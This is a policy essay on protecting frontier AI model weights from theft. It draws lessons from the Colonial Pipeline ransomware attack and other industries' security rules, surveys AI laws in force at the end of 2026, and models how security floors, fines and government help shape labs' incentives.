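Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it discovered that DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, had locked its office computers and demanded a ransom. The hackers had used the password of an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity. Colonial shut down the pipeline in case they could also reach the pipeline's controls, and didn't restart it until 12 May. At a Senate hearing a month after the attack, one senator put the number of filling stations without fuel at nearly 16,000 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

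The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had offered Colonial two voluntary reviews. According to Government Technology, one covered the company's critical facilities and the other its cybersecurity, and TSA had been able to do the cybersecurity review online since at least July 2020. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, denied that the company had refused. He said it had delayed the facilities review because the pandemic had closed its offices, and the cybersecurity review because it was moving to a new building. CyberScoop reported that Congresswoman Bonnie Watson Coleman, citing messages that went back to March 2020, told him that "delaying these assessments for so long amounts to declining them". The cybersecurity review hadn't happened when the hackers got in. Colonial then scheduled it for late July.

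The review might not have prevented the attack. Blount told the senators that the review worked like a questionnaire and would probably have missed the old account, which the company's own penetration tests had also missed. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the explanation is plausible.

At the hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan also asked whether Colonial had considered the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the American economy when deciding what to spend on security. Blount replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way." He said that Colonial had always concentrated on running the pipeline safely, and that its board had never turned down a request for security money. Still, a company that ignores the public's losses will tend to spend too little on security. In the three-move game, it bases its spending on its own loss, L, when the country's loss is H.

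Colonial got a great deal of government help after the attack. It called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The White House arranged for Colonial to deal with the whole government through the Energy Department, which held daily briefings. Officials let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. Colonial had paid the hackers 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, and by early June the Justice Department had recovered 63.7 of them.

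Nothing in the hearing suggests that anyone made this help conditional on Colonial's earlier cooperation. Senator Rob Portman gave the reason when he said that attacks on critical infrastructure "are attacks on our country itself". The case is weaker evidence about threats to withhold help, because TSA had never made one. Colonial also received the help during a visible fuel shortage, when refusing it would have been very hard, whereas an AI lab needs help before a theft.

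### From guidelines to orders

TSA relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews until late May 2021, when it issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines. Companies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a cybersecurity coordinator, compare their practices with TSA's recommendations and plan how to close the gaps. A second directive followed in July, most of it secret, according to FCW's *TSA ramps up fuel pipeline cyber strategy* (2021).

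A year later TSA rewrote the second directive around four results that companies had to achieve. TSA (2022) required them to:

- separate their office networks from their pipeline controls, so that either could keep working safely if hackers got into the other;
- control access to critical systems;
- monitor those systems continuously for threats;
- reduce the risk from software they hadn't updated.

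The first two relate directly to what went wrong at Colonial. An old account had weak access controls, and the company stopped the flow of fuel because it couldn't be sure the hackers were confined to the office network.

TSA could act quickly because Congress had already given it the power. TSA cites a law that lets its head issue a security directive immediately, without public consultation, if protecting transport requires it. The agency could therefore have compelled pipeline companies to improve security while it was still asking them to do so voluntarily. No American agency has an equally clear power to set security rules for AI labs, so Congress would probably have to create one. If Congress waited until a model was stolen, as TSA waited until the Colonial Pipeline attack, the rules would come too late to protect that model.

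Emergency orders are also an awkward basis for a permanent rule, because the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, has had to keep renewing them. DHS (2025) records that TSA extended the second series for another year in July 2024, and Dragos (2025), a company that sells security for industrial systems, describes a further edition. In November 2024, TSA (2024) announced a draft of a permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, which would require certain pipeline and rail companies to run cyber risk programmes and some bus companies to report incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, written after the Coast Guard had finished its own rule for shipping, still lists TSA's rule as a proposal.

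There is good evidence that pipeline companies obeyed, but much less that they became safer. TSA's head told senators in July 2021 that every company covered by the first directive had responded. That is evidence that they submitted their paperwork, not of how many attacks failed as a result, and a few years with few attacks might only mean that hackers had chosen other targets. In June 2021 GAO also found that TSA still hadn't fully fixed two weaknesses in its pipeline cybersecurity work that GAO had identified earlier.

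### What other industries' rules have achieved

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American security regimes outside the pipeline industry. They count seven, though one of their tables lists eight. The regimes cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified work, defence contractors, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few of them worked at AI labs at the time, and some officials declined to take part because a new administration was arriving.

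The researchers looked for features associated with better compliance. They concluded that a regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for violations, and their cases show how each of these can fail.

The electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for decades, and some companies ignored them. Congress made the standards enforceable after a huge blackout in 2003. The industry's own standards body had wanted enforceable standards because a single careless utility can cause blackouts for its neighbours. Frontier labs are in a similar position if spies target whichever lab is easiest to steal from.

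Self-assessment worked badly. The health department mostly let medical companies judge their own protection of patient records, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon found the same problem in 2019 with contractors, some of whom didn't use multifactor login. In response, it planned the independent assessments that it suspended in July 2026.

Outside checks can fail too. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security and found that some of them missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates. From 2010 to 2023 the health department cut its investigators by 30% while breaches and complaints rose. At one point it had 60 people to oversee more than a million organisations. A regulator of frontier labs would have far fewer companies to inspect. But it would need staff who could judge whether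 a lab could stop a foreign intelligence service, and labs and intelligence agencies would want to hire the same people.

Regulators rarely used their heaviest penalties. They usually gave a company that failed an inspection time to fix the problem, and reserved fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated breaches. Mitch and colleagues see this as a strength, since the aim is better security. It also means the threat of a fine can influence a company even if the regulator imposes few.

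For AI, the study sets out four options and rates each one.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
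| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The first option is a mandatory security floor. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department and assign models to risk tiers by the computing used to train them. Labs would submit security plans, report incidents and admit inspectors, and government hackers would test their defences. Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the breach, up to a suspension of operations.

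The ratings are judgements by the researchers, who say there is too little public data on the regulated companies' security to show which approach works best. They don't choose one approach, but think strict rules are justified if policymakers believe that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. For holdouts, coverage matters more than the overall rating. A lab that rejects a safety agreement could also decline to join an industry certification scheme or sell to the government, so only the first option would cover it.

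### What the law asks of labs at the end of 2026

The European Union comes closest to having a mandatory floor. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to give those models, and the hardware they run on, an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. A lab that signs the code must say which attackers it intends to stop, which must include outside criminals and its own insiders. The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption, strict access limits, checks on staff and outside security reviews, but a lab may use others that achieve the same ends.

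The code exempts a model less capable than one anybody can already download. The same reasoning makes H small for a lab whose models are no better than Moonshot's Kimi K3. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act's basic duty also applies to companies that didn't sign. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

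California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights against theft, and then follow it. A lab could comply by publishing a weak security plan and following it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

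New York has taken up a frontier AI measure called the RAISE Act, and Illinois has taken up SB 315. The RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws may not last in their present form because the White House has issued executive orders to halt state regulation of AI, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

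In January 2025 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a broad rule that included a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration announced in May that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule mainly limited where companies could choose to send weights, so it would have done little to stop spies from breaking into a server in California.

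| Measure | Position at the end of 2026 | What it does about weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Sets a general standard of security |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Adds specific measures to that standard |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Requires disclosure, and makes labs keep to what they disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Requires disclosure |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Dropped | Would have limited transfers abroad |

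The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of the laws because a company that broke its promises would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The accord does call for outside auditors, who could in principle examine how well the companies guard their model weights.

President Trump's June executive order also avoids compulsion, though Congress could still pass a security law. Labs may feel less free than the order suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration still hadn't published its framework in October. If labs think they need government approval to release a model, officials could ask for better security in return, but labs would have no published standard to work towards.

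*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Washington go further and create a federal scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards at each level. The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would have six months to publish the levels. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The scale measures what a model could do, which is a sensible basis for deciding how well to guard it because a thief would gain the same abilities.

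Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier labs should be a national responsibility, not a private business decision. They address the president, who can act faster than Congress. But his successor can undo what he does, whereas removing a security floor set by Congress would require a new law.

### Why a fine is easier to impose

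The three-move game needs a few more terms to include a floor. Let w be what it costs the lab each year to meet the floor, and p_f the chance of theft once it does. Let a be the chance that inspectors catch a lab that falls short, and F the fine. If the lab expects no help from the state, it meets the floor when

(p₀ − p_f)L + aF > w.

The first term is what better security is worth to the lab, and the second is the fine it expects to avoid.

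In an example with invented numbers, the floor costs the lab $3 billion a year and cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 20%. As in the main example, a theft would cost the country $100 billion, of which $20 billion falls on the lab. The floor therefore prevents $10 billion of expected harm, but only $2 billion of that would fall on the lab. Because the floor costs the lab $1 billion more than it saves the lab, the lab will comply only if the expected fine, aF, is more than $1 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine must be more than $2 billion.

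The fine has to be larger if the lab expects the state to step in anyway. Suppose the lab thinks government help will bring the chance of theft down to 10% whatever it does. Then the lab gains nothing from its own spending, and aF must exceed the full $3 billion. This is the same moral hazard that makes banks careless when they expect a rescue.

Once inspectors have found a lab below the floor, the government has good reason to collect the fine. The money moves from the lab to the Treasury, so the country loses only the cost of inspectors and lawyers. Closing the lab, however, could do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that shutting a leading lab for a month costs it and its customers $5 billion, after allowing for what customers can get from competitors. Even if the closure removed every chance of theft for that month, it would prevent only $2.5 billion of expected harm.

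| Response to a lab below the floor | Net result for the country |
|---|---|
| Fine of $2bn | Loses about $0.05bn in enforcement costs |
| No protective help for a year | Loses $19bn |
| Closing a leading lab for a month | Loses $2.5bn |
| Closing, for a month, a lab that competitors can mostly replace | Gains $1.5bn |

The last row assumes that customers and the lab lose only $1 billion because good alternatives exist. A regulator could credibly threaten to close that lab, but the same threat against the leading lab isn't credible, for much the same reason that the threat to withhold help isn't. The calculation also overstates the benefit of closure, because a lab that stops serving customers still has its weights on its servers unless somebody moves them offline.

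The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, which is some evidence that governments don't keep up such measures for long. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for measures between those two extremes. A regulator could fine a lab, or forbid it to release its next model until it had fixed its security. A release ban would hurt the lab without affecting its existing customers, although the country would also have to wait for the new model.

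A daily fine would work better than a single large one for a lab below the security floor, because the total keeps growing until the lab closes the gap. In the example, such a lab saves a net $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. Once inspectors had caught it, any daily fine above that amount would make fixing the problem cheaper than paying.

The penalties in today's laws vary widely by this measure. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the $1 billion that the lab must expect to lose, so the state would have to prove more than a thousand violations. The European fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in turnover, which would be enough if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. Customers and investors may also punish labs for bad security, and the more they do, the smaller the fine can be.

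A lab that is losing money might pay a fine by cutting its security budget, though the regulator could let it spend the fine on repairs instead. A government that relies on one lab's models might also be slow to prosecute it. I would still expect most governments to collect, because they would lose much less by fining a lab than by leaving it exposed to spies. But a regulator with its own budget and powers would be safer than one that needed permission from agencies that depend on the lab.

 

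### What a floor would leave undone

The biggest weakness of a security floor is that the government has to set it at a level labs can reach. Gekker and colleagues put SL5 at least five years away, so every lab would violate a law that required it now. Requiring only SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs, would not stop the attackers the country fears most.

Even a modest floor would stop weaker thieves, who might otherwise sell what they stole to a state. It would also apply to every lab at once, which matters if spies choose the easiest target. In the earlier example of five equal labs, a floor that brought all five down to a 20% chance of theft would cut the country's risk from 30% to 20% without any lab having to sign an agreement. Congress could also set a timetable, with SL3 first and SL4 a few years later.

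Labs would need the state's help to reach much higher levels of security. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government penetration tests and staff vetting, and *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls for government help with models that labs haven't yet released. A demanding security floor would therefore make it harder to refuse help to a holdout, because the government would be fining the lab for lacking something that only the government could provide, and a court might not uphold that fine.

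Small companies are likely to find any security floor hardest to meet. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees see the rules for classified and defence work as a serious barrier. Big labs might even welcome expensive rules that kept new competitors out. California's revenue threshold avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies, but a small lab can have a dangerous model or a valuable training method. Tying the duty to what a model can do would cover such a lab, and the government could then pay part of its costs. If protecting the model prevents $10 billion of expected harm, a subsidy of several hundred million dollars is well worth paying.

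Rules also go out of date. At the Colonial hearing, Senator Ron Johnson doubted that the government could keep its standards current, and worried that it would punish companies for being victims of crime. He preferred private certification, with insurers charging less to companies that did well. The rules for chemical plants support his first point, since the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for them in more than a decade. Congress then let the whole programme's legal authority lapse in 2023. TSA's rules should stay current longer because they specify results and let companies choose the methods, but inspectors then have to judge whether each company's methods are good enough.

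An insurer that covers the lab's losses has reason to charge only for L, which is $20 billion in the example, and not for the other $80 billion, unless the lab would have to compensate the public. It would therefore ask for more security than a careless lab would choose, but less than the country needs.

A floor would also change the bargaining over the safety agreement. At a 20% chance of theft, state help that lowers it to 10% still prevents $10 billion of expected harm for $1 billion, so the government would keep helping holdouts. It could credibly refuse only if the floor brought the chance of theft below 11%. Chari and Kehoe's limits on bank debt work the same way, by reducing the damage a refusal would do.

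But the floor also makes help less valuable to the lab. Help was worth $4 billion before the floor. With the floor at 20% it is worth $2 billion, no more than the cost of joining the agreement, and at 11% it would be worth $0.2 billion. If the floor were strict enough for the government to refuse help safely, hardly any lab would sign the agreement to avoid being refused.

A government with a good security floor would therefore have to get its safety agreement some other way. It could offer contracts or other private benefits, or write the safety commitments into law and fine labs that broke them. That law would be harder to pass than the security floor, because labs and legislators disagree more about when to delay a model than about whether to secure its weights.
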